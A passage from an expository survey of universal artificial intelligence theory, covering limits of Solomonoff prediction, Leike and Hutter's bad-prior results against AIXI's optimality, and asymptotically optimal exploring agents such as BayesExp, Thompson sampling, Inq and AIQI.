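To see why, imagine a program that searches through all proofs in the system until it finds one for a given n, then prints the predictor that the proof is about. The program needs a fixed number of bits, plus the bits that specify n, which number about 20 or 30 if n is a million. The predictor it prints can't be more complex than the program itself, but a predictor that powerful needs about a million bits, so the search never succeeds. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of system and machine, the limit is on the order of n = 1,000.

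A thousand bits is only 125 bytes, so the limit is low. Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, and that the same is true of agents, because they have to predict their rewards. But the theorem only rules out proving the full guarantee, which covers all computable sequences, including those that would take too long for anyone to compute. We can still prove strong guarantees for narrower classes, as Legg does for sequences that can be computed within a time limit.

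### A ladder without a top

Computable predictors can still improve on one another without end. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, constructs one such improvement explicitly. In a primitive-recursive program, every loop has a limit on its repetitions before it starts. These programs always finish, and a computer can list them all. Leshem's predictor combines primitive-recursive forecasters from a list, adding new ones at steps 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, and gives more weight to those that have done well. On every sequence, its average error is no worse in the long run than that of any forecaster on the list.

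Leshem constructs a computable sequence on which every primitive-recursive predictor does no better in the long run than flipping a coin. His own predictor's average error on that sequence shrinks to zero if its list is in a suitable order.

Putnam's construction also defeats Leshem's predictor. Combining a wider class of programs, such as all those that standard arithmetic can prove will always finish, gives a predictor that again lies outside the class it combines. No computer can list exactly the programs that always finish, so each such class leaves out some computable predictors and can always be widened further.

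Putnam's conflict also arises when evidence and theories are expressed as sentences instead of digits. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, ask for probabilities over a language that includes arithmetic, so that it can express scientific hypotheses. Several natural proposals lead to probabilities that no arithmetical formula can define. Weakening the requirements in the most natural way makes the probabilities definable but still not computable.

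### Is the uncomputable ideal a best predictor?

Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. He thinks the most promising defence of the idea resembles an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach that although we cannot prove a method will succeed, perhaps we can prove that it will succeed if any method does. A mixture over all computable predictors has this property, but it isn't computable, so nobody could use it. Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin widened the class to probabilities that a program can approximate from below, and this wider class has a universal member. But making a forecast requires dividing two such probabilities, and the result is no longer in the class. The same problem recurs if we allow more powerful imaginary computers.

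Solomonoff answered that the ideal can serve as a "gold standard" for methods we can run. Sterkenburg doubts this too, because every computable predictor counts as an approximation to the ideal on some universal machine, so the advice to approximate it rules out no computable predictor. Every approximation also loses the property that made the ideal special, the ability to learn all computable patterns. Defenders often say that the choice of machine stops mattering with enough data, and that approximation gets around uncomputability. Sterkenburg notes that they cannot rely on both answers at once, because the predictions of two approximations may never converge.

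He also doubts that the method's success supports a preference for simplicity. The mixture learns because of dominance, which holds for any weights as long as every source's weight is above zero. The weights do affect how quickly it learns, since the bound on its errors is smaller when the true source has a larger weight. But favoring short programs only helps if the true source has a short program on the chosen machine.

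These objections show that the theory provides no way to build a predictor or to determine which of two practical methods is closer to the ideal. Its limit on any rival's advantage still holds. A computable predictor that a programmer can specify in 1,000 bits will never outscore the ideal by more than 1,000 bits in total, on any data. That advantage is negligible over a million digits, and in this sense prediction does have a best method, although no computer can run it. The limit is almost useless over a hundred digits, because a predictor that always assigns a probability of one half loses only 100 bits.

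## Is AIXI the optimal agent?

Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000) extended Solomonoff's predictor into an agent that chooses actions to pursue rewards, now known as AIXI. Hutter expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no other program could learn or solve problems significantly faster, counted in steps of interaction with the world. This was the paper's main claim, but Hutter had no proof of it. Fifteen years later, Hutter and Jan Leike published theorems that removed most of the support for the claim.

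### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI treats every possible world as a program that reads the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A program of ℓ bits starts with the weight 2^−ℓ, as in Solomonoff induction, and AIXI discards any program whose output conflicts with the history so far. It then gives each policy π a total:

the sum of 2^−ℓ(q) · R(π, q) over every program q that fits the history

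Here R(π, q) is the reward that π would collect in world q between now and the end of the agent's life. If the agent has no fixed lifetime, R is a discounted sum. AIXI takes the first action of the policy with the largest total, observes the result, and repeats the calculation.

Suppose a machine has two buttons, A and B, and the agent has pressed A three times for a reward of 0.5 each time. AIXI rules out a 9-bit program in which A gives no reward, because it doesn't fit this history. Suppose only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and A gives 0.5 in both. B gives nothing in the 10-bit program and 1 in the 12-bit program. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI assigns a probability of 0.2 to B giving a reward.

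| Steps left | Expected total from pressing A throughout | Expected total from trying B once, then keeping the better button |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

AIXI presses A when three steps are left and B when ten are left. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because the totals already include the benefit of what it would learn.

No computer can run AIXI, for the same reason that none can run Solomonoff's predictor. But would AIXI be the best agent if a computer could run it?

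### The case for AIXI

In 2003 Hutter argued that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". He called it unbiased because its design does not depend on which world it will face. He thought the formula had only one significant setting, how far ahead the agent plans, and that the choice of universal machine mattered only slightly. In a 2000 paper, he suggested that most problems of balancing exploration against reward vanish if the agent plans far enough ahead or starts from a general enough prior.

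AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, since it maximises average reward under its own prior. Hutter compares this with a standard treatment of slot machines whose odds are unknown, in which statisticians assume that all odds are equally likely and call the strategy with the highest expected winnings optimal. AIXI applies the same reasoning to all computable environments, but gives simpler ones more weight. Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one.

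A measure of intelligence seemed to provide further support. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a single number for how well an agent achieves its goals across a wide range of environments. There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter therefore weight them by simplicity:

Υ(π) = the sum of 2^−K(ν) · V(π, ν) over all computable environments ν

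where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν, and V(π, ν) is the value of π in ν from the start. If the two button worlds were the only ones and the agent had ten steps, then pressing B throughout would score 0.2 per step, pressing A throughout 0.5, and trying B once 0.56.

The weights depend on a world's complexity, which can differ from its difficulty. A world may have intricate workings and still give the full reward whatever the agent does. The score also favours good judgment over luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Saying yes wins the note, except in the thirteenth round, when it gets the player shot. Someone too dim to notice the pattern might say no and survive, but would do badly in the many simpler worlds where saying yes always wins the note.

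*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions across many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. If we accept the weights, AIXI has the highest possible score, provided that the agent and the measure use the same universal machine. But this adds nothing to the claim that AIXI is Bayes-optimal, because Υ(π) is the average that AIXI maximises. The case for AIXI as the optimal agent therefore rests on Bayes-optimality and Pareto optimality. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that both guarantee very little.

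### A prior under which no action matters

Suppose the agent cares only about what happens in its first m steps. Leike and Hutter modify an ordinary universal machine so that every program begins with m extra bits, which scramble the agent's actions. For example, if the third bit is 1, the machine swaps left and right in the agent's third action before the rest of the program reads it, and if the bit is 0, the machine leaves the action unchanged.

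With m = 2, there are four possible scramblers, each with a quarter of the weight. If the agent plays left twice, each scrambler turns this into a different pair: left-left, left-right, right-left or right-right. If the agent plays right and then left, the result is the same four pairs with the same weights. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call this weighting the indifference prior.

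They concede that the machine is unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the result no longer holds if the agent runs longer than the machine's designer planned. Solomonoff's error bound is also useless for the first m digits on such a machine. Leike adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time, from taking any action.

### A prior that enforces obedience

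The dogmatic prior does more damage, and it also works on agents that value rewards at every future step. It can be built around any computable policy π, however foolish, such as always pressing A. A world ν behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν switches to "hell", where the reward is 0 at every step from then on. The dogmatic prior gives a weight of 1/2 to ν and ε/2 to ξ, where ε is a small positive number. It is still a universal prior, because every computable world keeps some weight.

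With ε = 0.01, the weights are 0.5 and 0.005, so the odds are 100 to 1 that disobedience leads to hell. These odds stay the same for as long as the agent obeys, because ν and ξ make identical predictions about an obedient agent. Suppose that π has an expected value of 0.02 under ξ, on a scale where the best possible value is 1. At each step, AIXI compares two prospects:

- If it obeys, its expected value is at least 0.02.
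- If it disobeys, it gets 0 with probability 100/101 and at most 1 with probability 1/101, so its expected value is at most 0.0099.

AIXI therefore obeys, even if a single press of B would bring the maximum reward forever. In general, disobeying is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, so AIXI follows π until the expected value of doing so falls to about ε, when it has almost no reward left to lose. In the earlier example, the agent risked only one step's reward by trying B, so ten steps were enough to justify it. Under the dogmatic prior, the agent expects that it would probably lose all future reward by trying B.

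This can ruin AIXI's performance on very simple tasks. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third digit right. AIXI will then keep earning a third of the available reward, while guessing by coin toss would earn half. Given a row of slot machines, AIXI can stay forever at any machine that pays more than the threshold.

Leike and Hutter mention two exceptions. The threat of hell cannot deter an agent that cares only about its next reward, because the agent gives no weight to later rewards. A Bayesian agent ends up acting optimally if its prior covers only a suitable class of worlds where no mistake is permanent, and if it plans further and further ahead.

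### How AIXI can score near the bottom

A version of AIXI that minimises expected reward gets the lowest possible Legg–Hutter score. No program can compute this agent's whole policy, but a finite table can store what it would do in its first few hundred steps. At γ = 0.99, a program that follows such a table for 459 steps will score within 0.01 of the minimum, whatever it does afterwards.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate this program. The program's expected value is small but above zero, because some worlds give high reward whatever the agent does, so we can set the prior's threshold below that value. So for any universal machine used in the measure, AIXI with a prior based on some other machine scores close to the minimum.

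Keeping AIXI the same and changing the measure is even easier. Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left, in a world where going left leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If the measure gives this world a weight of 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. We can also choose a measure that favours any computable policy. For example, if the measure uses a prior that is dogmatic about doing nothing, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

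### Every policy is unbeaten

Whether an agent is Bayes-optimal depends on the prior. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality, which doesn't depend on the prior, can't distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

Suppose one agent always presses A, and a rival alternates between A and B, starting with A. The rival may do much better in some world, but it does not beat the first agent in every world. The rival presses B at step 2, so it does worse in a world that gives a reward of 1 forever to any agent that presses A at that step and 0 forever to any other.

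The same construction works for any policy π. If another policy does better than π somewhere, the two must choose different actions after some history. The constructed world replays the observations and rewards of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes π's action and 0 forever to any other. This world is computable even if π is not, because its program only needs to contain one finite history and one action.

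Pareto optimality therefore cannot distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random. The environment that keeps an agent from being Pareto dominated is also quite simple, with only finitely many internal states, so excluding more exotic environments would not help.

### Why prediction is safer than action

The dogmatic prior, which can keep AIXI pressing the wrong button for ever, would hardly hurt a predictor. With ε = 0.01, it gives every history at least 1/200 of the probability that the ordinary mixture gives it. By the argument behind dominance, a predictor that uses the dogmatic prior loses at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, in total compared with one that uses the ordinary mixture, however much data they see.

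A predictor sees the next digit no matter what it forecasts, so every false hypothesis that makes different forecasts must eventually fail. AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. It learns to predict these correctly, and its estimate of its own policy's value approaches the truth. But its false belief is about what would happen if it acted differently, and it never collects evidence about that.

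Hutter noted this gap in 2000. AIXI's predictions are guaranteed to converge to the truth only along the history that actually occurs, but its choices also depend on predictions about other possible histories. Hutter thought the choices might converge anyway, since good error bounds exist for prediction despite a similar gap. The dogmatic prior shows that the choices need not converge, so AIXI has no invariance theorem.

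Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting. Early rewards count for more, so a discounting agent has to start collecting them before it has explored much, while it still relies on its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise notes that a bad prior can stop AIXI from ever acting optimally, and that extra exploration can reduce this problem.

### The search for a natural machine

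To defend AIXI on the grounds that nobody would choose such a perverse machine, we would need a principled way to tell good machines from bad ones.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to find a natural universal machine. He compares a simple universal machine with a bad one. If the bad machine's input is a single 0, it prints a particular string of a million random digits. If the input begins with 1, it runs the rest as the simple machine would. The string has a probability of more than one half on the bad machine and about 2^−1,000,000 on the simple one. The bad machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the simple machine, but the simple machine needs about a million bits to imitate the bad one. Müller therefore proposed that unnatural machines are those that are hard for other machines to imitate.

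To make this precise, Müller fed random bits to a universal machine. After reading some of them, the machine may behave exactly like a different universal machine, so the bits produce a walk from machine to machine. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is.

Müller proved that the walk from machine to machine doesn't settle. It can drift forever along an endless chain of machines, because each is more likely than the one before to turn into the next. Müller compares these machines to a computer virus, because each imitates many slightly altered copies of itself.

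Another proof shows a more general obstacle. Renaming all outputs, for example by exchanging every 0 and 1, does not change how easily machines simulate each other, so a string must have the same probability as each of its infinitely many renamed versions. Infinitely many equal probabilities would add up to more than 1 unless they were all zero. Some smaller collections of machines do give a stable result, but so do their renamed versions, and there is no reason to prefer one collection over another. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail.

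AIXI's defenders only have to exclude the bad machines, which is less than Müller wanted. One of Hutter's proposals is to accept a machine only if a short program can imitate it on an agreed reference machine. We could also require that a short program on the accepted machine can imitate the reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

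Their own calculations suggest that the test is also too weak. For an agent that lives m steps, the indifference machine needs up to m extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, so the test could exclude it when m is large. But the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits when ε = 0.01. For the ordinary machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the program mainly has to describe the ordinary machine and the policy π, and a policy like "always press A" takes very few bits to describe. A limit on program length would therefore have to be very strict to rule out dogmatism about simple policies.

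An ordinary programming language may still be fairly safe in practice, because its programs for "disobedience brings 0 forever" and "disobedience brings 1 forever" are about the same length, so the two possibilities should roughly cancel out. But this is only a plausibility argument, and Leike and Hutter leave open what else a natural machine would need.

### Guiding the agent while it learns

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, thinks there is no one correct prior, so looking for it is a mistake. Kosoy suggests starting with a learning phase in which a human operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try various actions.

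This would work well against the dogmatic prior described above. If the operator makes the agent press B once and anything other than hell follows, the observation rules out ν. AIXI then acts on the ordinary mixture alone.

However, a prior can also favour a world in which the punishments begin only after the learning phase ends. No matter how long the operator makes that phase, some universal prior would survive it. The agent might also start out with a false belief that is too dangerous to test, such as that blowing up the sun would bring enormous rewards. Kosoy accepts that a very unreasonable prior would take extremely long to correct, so we would need to start from a reasonable one even with a learning phase.

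### Is caution a fault?

Cole Wyeth defended AIXI in a January 2025 post titled "Rebuttals for ~all criticisms of AIXI". Wyeth has since renamed the post "responses to all criticisms of aixi" and calls the old title "a drastic overstatement". Wyeth now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough. Wyeth and Hutter try to prove one group of them, about AIXI's failures as a model of an agent that is part of its own world, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

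Wyeth sees the bad priors as natural and no real obstacle to the theory, since the choice of machine just builds in some knowledge. AIXI doesn't explore when it judges the risk too great, and Wyeth considers this reasonable. People who believe that an experiment will probably kill them are right not to try it, even if the belief is false. Like Kosoy, Wyeth notes that we could correct AIXI's mistakes by giving it a suitable history to learn from.

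This is a good defence of how AIXI handles its beliefs, but it is incompatible with the claim that AIXI is unbiased. If the machine can contain built-in knowledge, it can also contain built-in errors, and two versions of AIXI with different machines may behave completely differently.

Wyeth has also become more worried about unintended errors in the prior. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that some short programs simulate whole universes whose inhabitants might try to manipulate anyone who predicts with a universal prior. Wyeth first thought this argument was weak but now finds it plausible, and describes it as a needlessly complicated example of how bad priors can prevent exploration.

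### What a relative theory keeps

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, because what counts as intelligent depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. They allow that it may still serve as a gold standard for AI. Once we choose a prior and a way of discounting future rewards, no agent has a higher expected discounted reward under that prior than AIXI. AIXI then specifies exactly how to turn the prior into actions, including when to explore and when to settle for a known reward.

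In some classes of environments, a single policy can eventually earn as much per step, on average, as an agent that knew its environment from the start. Hutter had also proved that a Bayesian agent whose prior covers such a class will eventually earn that much too, whatever exact weights the prior assigns. These classes include slot machines, repeated games and prediction problems. The class of all computable environments does not qualify, because it contains worlds like the two levers, where one wrong pull is permanent.

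Leike and Hutter find only one standard of optimality that is non-trivial, does not depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, and can be met in every computable environment. This standard, weak asymptotic optimality, requires only that the gap between the agent's performance and the best possible performance shrink to zero on average over time. AIXI does not always meet it, but some agents that explore more do.

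## Can an agent end up acting optimally in every environment?

An agent that starts out ignorant may still become asymptotically optimal, meaning that the gap between its value and the best value it can still achieve shrinks to zero. The question is whether one agent can do this in every computable environment.

Kosoy explains in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that such guarantees are appealing because an agent lives in one world, and a high average over many imagined worlds does not ensure that it does well in that one. Humans evolved to gather berries and flee lions, yet they can write code and design rockets, which hints that a learner can succeed far outside the conditions that shaped it.

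### Strong and weak optimality

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of the standard. The gap must shrink to zero for a strongly optimal agent, while for a weakly optimal agent only the average gap over all steps so far must do so. A weakly optimal agent can therefore keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps they take up shrinks to zero.

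Leike gives an example with two slot machines, where one always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. Suppose an agent pulls the bad machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good one at all other steps. It makes only 20 mistakes in the first million steps, so it is weakly optimal here. But at γ = 0.9, the agent loses a tenth of the available value each time it makes a mistake. The gap between its value and the optimal value therefore keeps returning to at least 0.1, so the agent is not strongly optimal.

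### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal in all computable environments. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) refuted this and extended the result to any fixed prior. So the problem is not limited to the dogmatic prior, under which the agent expects to get the minimum reward forever ("hell") if it deviates from a particular policy.

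Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example without any such threat. Button A always pays 0.5. Button B pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 at every step from then on. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that B never pays, 1/4 that it pays from step 0, 1/12 that it pays from step 1, and less for each later step. With γ = 0.9, trying B once at the start is worth

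0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

while pressing A forever is worth 0.5. So the agent should explore early on.

Now suppose it tries B at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that B never pays is then 102/103. Even if B paid 1 forever in every other case, another try would be worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

The agent therefore presses A. Pressing A reveals nothing about B, so the calculation never changes and the agent never tries B again. If B starts to give reward at step 200, the agent will earn 0.5 forever when it could earn 1.

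Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". Leike's version of the general proof uses a world where pressing A gives a reward of 0.5 and pressing B starts a run of zero rewards so long that it covers almost all of the future the agent cares about. An agent that kept pressing B would learn to predict the low value of doing so correctly. But it also keeps some weight on the true world, where pressing A is worth 0.5, so at some point it must permanently prefer A. Another world can behave identically until then and afterwards give a much larger reward for pressing B.

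### What deterministic agents cannot do

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any other agent could do better. They proved three negative results about deterministic agents, meaning agents whose history fully determines their next action.

No deterministic agent is strongly optimal, at least under any computable discounting scheme. Suppose going up pays 0.5, going down pays nothing, and γ = 0.9. The next three steps then carry 27 percent of the weight of all future rewards. An agent about to go down three times in a row has a value of at most about 0.36, when it could have 0.5 by always going up. A strongly optimal agent therefore never goes down three times in a row after some step T.

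A second world is identical up to step T. After that, the third consecutive move down gives a reward of 1, and so does every later move down. The agent sees the same rewards as in the first world, so it acts the same way and never discovers this. Its value is at most 0.5, while going down at every step has a value of 0.81. An agent that stops exploring, as strong optimality in the first world requires, therefore can't be strongly optimal in the second.

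Weak optimality allows endless exploration, but only if the agent doesn't look too far ahead. At γ = 0.99, a trial of 459 steps covers 99 percent of the weight the agent gives to future rewards, however old it is. Lattimore and Hutter also consider an agent that gives step k the weight 1/(k(k + 1)). At step t, half of its remaining weight lies beyond step 2t, so after a million steps it would need a trial of about a million more to learn an alternative's value. If it keeps running such trials, they take up a fixed share of its life and the average gap cannot vanish. If it stops, it can miss the best rewards in an environment where reaching them takes a trial that long. Under this discounting, no deterministic agent is even weakly optimal.

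No computable agent is weakly optimal under any discounting. As in Putnam's argument about prediction, a world can run the agent's program and give a reward of 1 for whichever action the agent does not take. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) note in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that a simple modification extends the argument to programs that use random numbers. For instance, a world could reward the action that the agent is less likely to choose.

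Lattimore and Hutter think this is less serious than it looks, because the world that defeats a program is about as complex as the program itself, and most of nature is not adversarial. A computable agent might still be weakly optimal in an extremely large class of worlds. They are more worried about worlds that contain another learner, since each learner could keep becoming more complex than the other without limit. Leike also describes a weakly optimal agent that a program can approximate. The program revises its choice of action finitely many times, but it has no way to determine which revision is the last.

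### How randomness helps

The argument against strong optimality relies on there being a step T after which the agent never explores for long enough. A random agent may have no such step. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, the probability falls toward zero, but the expected number of explorations, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. It is about 14 after a million steps and 28 after a trillion. The agent's value is an average over its own random choices, so a small chance of wasting time on exploration barely lowers it.

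Lattimore and Hutter used the same idea for a weakly optimal agent. It goes through a list of computable worlds and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. At each step t, with probability 1/t, it also begins log t steps of random actions. With natural logarithms, it explores for about a hundred of the first million steps. Under geometric discounting, the agent is weakly optimal in every deterministic computable world.

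Exploring with probability 1/t at step t is not enough for strong optimality. Suppose an agent can learn something only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so on average the agent explores at only one of these steps. These steps are too rare to affect the average gap, but a strongly optimal agent has to get them right too. Cohen and colleagues therefore favour agents that explore according to how much they expect to learn.

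### Agents that explore enough

BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced and Leike later revised, usually acts like AIXI. But whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount by exploring, it spends an entire horizon learning as much as it can. This threshold falls over time. An agent that starts with 1,024 equally likely worlds has only 10 bits to learn about which one it is in. With a suitable prior, the total is finite even for all computable worlds, so the periods of exploration become rarer. BayesExp is weakly optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

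Thompson sampling began in 1933 as a method for choosing between slot machines. The agent draws one world at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that world for one horizon, and then draws again. In the example with buttons A and B, suppose the agent has just tried B at step 100 and failed. The chance that its next draw is a world where B has started to give reward rises over time towards 1 in 103. So the agent will eventually try B again, whereas the Bayes-optimal agent never will.

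Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected gap between the Thompson sampling agent's value and the optimal value shrinks to zero, however the agent discounts future rewards. The true world's weight never vanishes, so the agent keeps drawing that world and following the best policy for it. Worlds that overestimate the reward lose weight once the agent tests them.

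Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. In Leike's counterexample, the agent may draw a world where two steps in an unusual direction lead to a prize. After the first step, the agent would do best to turn back, but it is committed to the second. At γ = 0.9, it loses at least 0.045 in value each time, and this happens infinitely often. The exploration can also not be worth the reward lost. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.999, one of a thousand others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent stays with the safe machine, while Thompson sampling tries about 500 of the others before it finds the best.

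In 2019 Cohen and colleagues presented Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), the first agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, which are plans for learning as much as possible in m steps. At each step it follows an m-step expedition with a probability proportional to how much it expects to learn from it, up to a maximum of 1/(m²(m + 1)).

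For a three-step expedition, the maximum chance is 1 in 36. Inq decides afresh at every step, so its chance of choosing the same expedition three times in a row is at most 1 in 46,656. Deciding afresh avoids the commitment that undermines Thompson sampling, though it looks wasteful. There is only a finite amount to learn, so Inq's chance of exploring falls to zero. By then it can predict the results of any course of action over any fixed number of steps.

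The proof requires a bounded horizon, such as geometric discounting gives. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent can be strongly optimal if its horizon grows without limit. They also tested a computable approximation of Inq in small grid worlds where one cell dispensed rewards. The approximation did about as well as BayesExp, and on the 20 × 20 grid it beat Thompson sampling. When the Thompson sampling agent drew a hypothesis that put the dispenser beyond its six-step planning range, it moved at random instead of heading for unvisited cells.

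### Predicting rewards without modelling the world

BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all reason about which world they are in. AIQI, the model-free agent that Yegon Kim and Juho Lee describe in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, does not. For each available action, it predicts its own return, meaning the discounted reward over the next H steps. It then takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small probability τ it acts at random instead.

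The predictions come from a weighted mixture of many predictors, as in Solomonoff induction, but the return on an action is known only after H steps. Kim and Lee therefore insert completed returns into the history at intervals of N steps, where N is at least H. They use N separate mixtures so that one is always ready to make the next prediction.

The theorem shows that for any margin ε above zero, AIQI with suitable settings will, with probability 1, eventually keep its gap within ε or arbitrarily close to it. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is enough to act at random once in 1,000 steps, round returns down to the nearest thousandth, look 66 steps ahead, and use an interval of 104 steps. The settings have to be this fine because a small error can recur at every step, and at γ = 0.9 the repeated errors can add up to ten times a single error. No deterministic agent can guarantee a margin below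 0.25.

The guarantee applies only if AIQI's mixtures contain a correct predictor of its returns. The condition is self-referential because AIQI's returns depend on its actions, its actions depend on its predictions, and its predictions depend on what the mixtures contain. This is a version of the grain-of-truth problem, and theorists can satisfy the condition with an idealised device called a reflective oracle.

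AIQI can also fail if it learns from a history that another policy produced. It may then choose the actions that would be best if that policy took over afterwards. AIXI does better, because it succeeds on such a history whenever some policy can succeed on it in every world under consideration.

Kim and Lee use the same method to repair a proof about Self-AIXI, an agent that learns models of the world and of its own behaviour. The original 2023 proof relied on assumptions that Wyeth has criticised as unjustified. If Self-AIXI also acts at random with a small fixed probability, it comes within a chosen margin of optimal without those assumptions.

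| Agent | When it explores | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | When it expects to learn more than a falling threshold | Weak optimality | Horizon grows more slowly than age |
| Thompson sampling | When it draws a world that calls for an untested policy | Expected gap shrinks to zero | None on discounting |
| Inq | At random, more often when it expects to learn more | Strong optimality | Bounded horizon |
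| AIQI | At random, at a fixed low rate | Gap ends up within a chosen margin | Mixtures contain a correct predictor of its own returns |

These designs work in very different ways, so asymptotic optimality does not single out one best algorithm. It also cannot rank two versions of the same design. Leike points out that the criterion does not depend on any finite number of steps, so an agent can be "arbitrarily lazy" for a billion steps and still satisfy it.

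### Traps

We can picture Kosoy's version of the two levers as two doors that lock behind the agent. One door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to no reward, and which is which depends on the world. As with the levers, an agent behind the wrong door still counts as asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that even an agent that deliberately sought out such a trap would count as optimal in this sense.

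A different measure, regret, does count the loss. It is the total reward an agent has missed compared with a policy that knew the world from the start. An agent that has spent m steps behind the wrong door has a regret of m. An agent that picks a door at random has an expected regret of m/2 in both worlds, and any other agent does worse in one of them. Researchers usually call a class of worlds learnable if some agent's regret grows more slowly than m in every world in the class, so that its average loss per step approaches zero. The class of all computable worlds is not learnable in this sense.

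Leike and colleagues proved that if the agent can recover from its mistakes and the discounting is well behaved, any agent whose expected gap shrinks to zero has regret that grows more slowly than m. Thompson sampling is one such agent. Recovering from mistakes roughly means that however badly an agent has behaved so far, the value it can still attain approaches that of an agent that has acted optimally throughout.

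The recovery condition is hard to meet under geometric discounting. If repairing a mistake always takes ten steps without reward and γ = 0.9, the agent loses 65 percent of its value, no matter how late the mistake occurs. When the agent's horizon instead grows slowly with age, the same ten steps matter less and less. But many real mistakes cannot be repaired. Kosoy notes that this problem is especially serious when other agents are present, because they remember what happened.

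### A 20-bit password

Even worlds without traps can take an extremely long time to learn. In another of Kosoy's examples, the agent types a password into a terminal one binary digit at a time. The right password brings rewards, and a wrong one sends the agent back to the beginning. The agent can recover from any mistake, and if it knew the password, it could enter it within a few dozen steps from anywhere in the game.

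A password of 20 bits has 1,048,576 possible values. An agent that knows nothing about it needs 524,288 tries on average. Each try takes at least 20 steps, so the average search lasts more than ten million steps. One extra bit roughly doubles the length of the search.

The example shows that an agent's regret can grow exponentially with the length of the world's description, even when no state is far from any other. This rules out a general bound that grows only moderately with that length. Specifying this world takes only 20 bits plus the rules of the game, but each failure rules out only one possibility, as in the search for a single point among a million.

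An agent can be asymptotically optimal despite such delays, even if it cares about little beyond its next few hundred steps. AIQI can be even slower. With two actions and τ = 0.001, its random moves have about a 1 in 10³³ chance of producing one particular sequence of ten actions. Leike concludes that guarantees for finite times would be ideal but are impossible in such general environments without further assumptions.

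### The danger of trying everything

An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep testing alternatives, and some of them may be fatal. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that a strongly optimal agent in a dangerous world will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

The proof rests on the "Try Everything" lemma. To end up acting optimally in every computable world, an agent must keep trying every computable plan with a fixed number of steps, forever, in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If the agent has tried a plan only five times in such a situation, some computable world fits everything it has seen but pays the maximum reward forever after a sixth try. To be optimal in that world, the agent has to try a sixth time. The same reasoning applies to every later try.

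If each try of the plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, the agent's chance of surviving 10,000 tries is about 1 in 22,000, and that chance tends to zero as the tries continue.

The theorem assumes that the true world contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. In a heaven, the agent could safely stop exploring because nothing could be better. But Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even if the assumption fails. AIQI, which is more recent than the theorem, does too, because its random actions will eventually produce any fixed sequence of actions if the opportunity keeps recurring.

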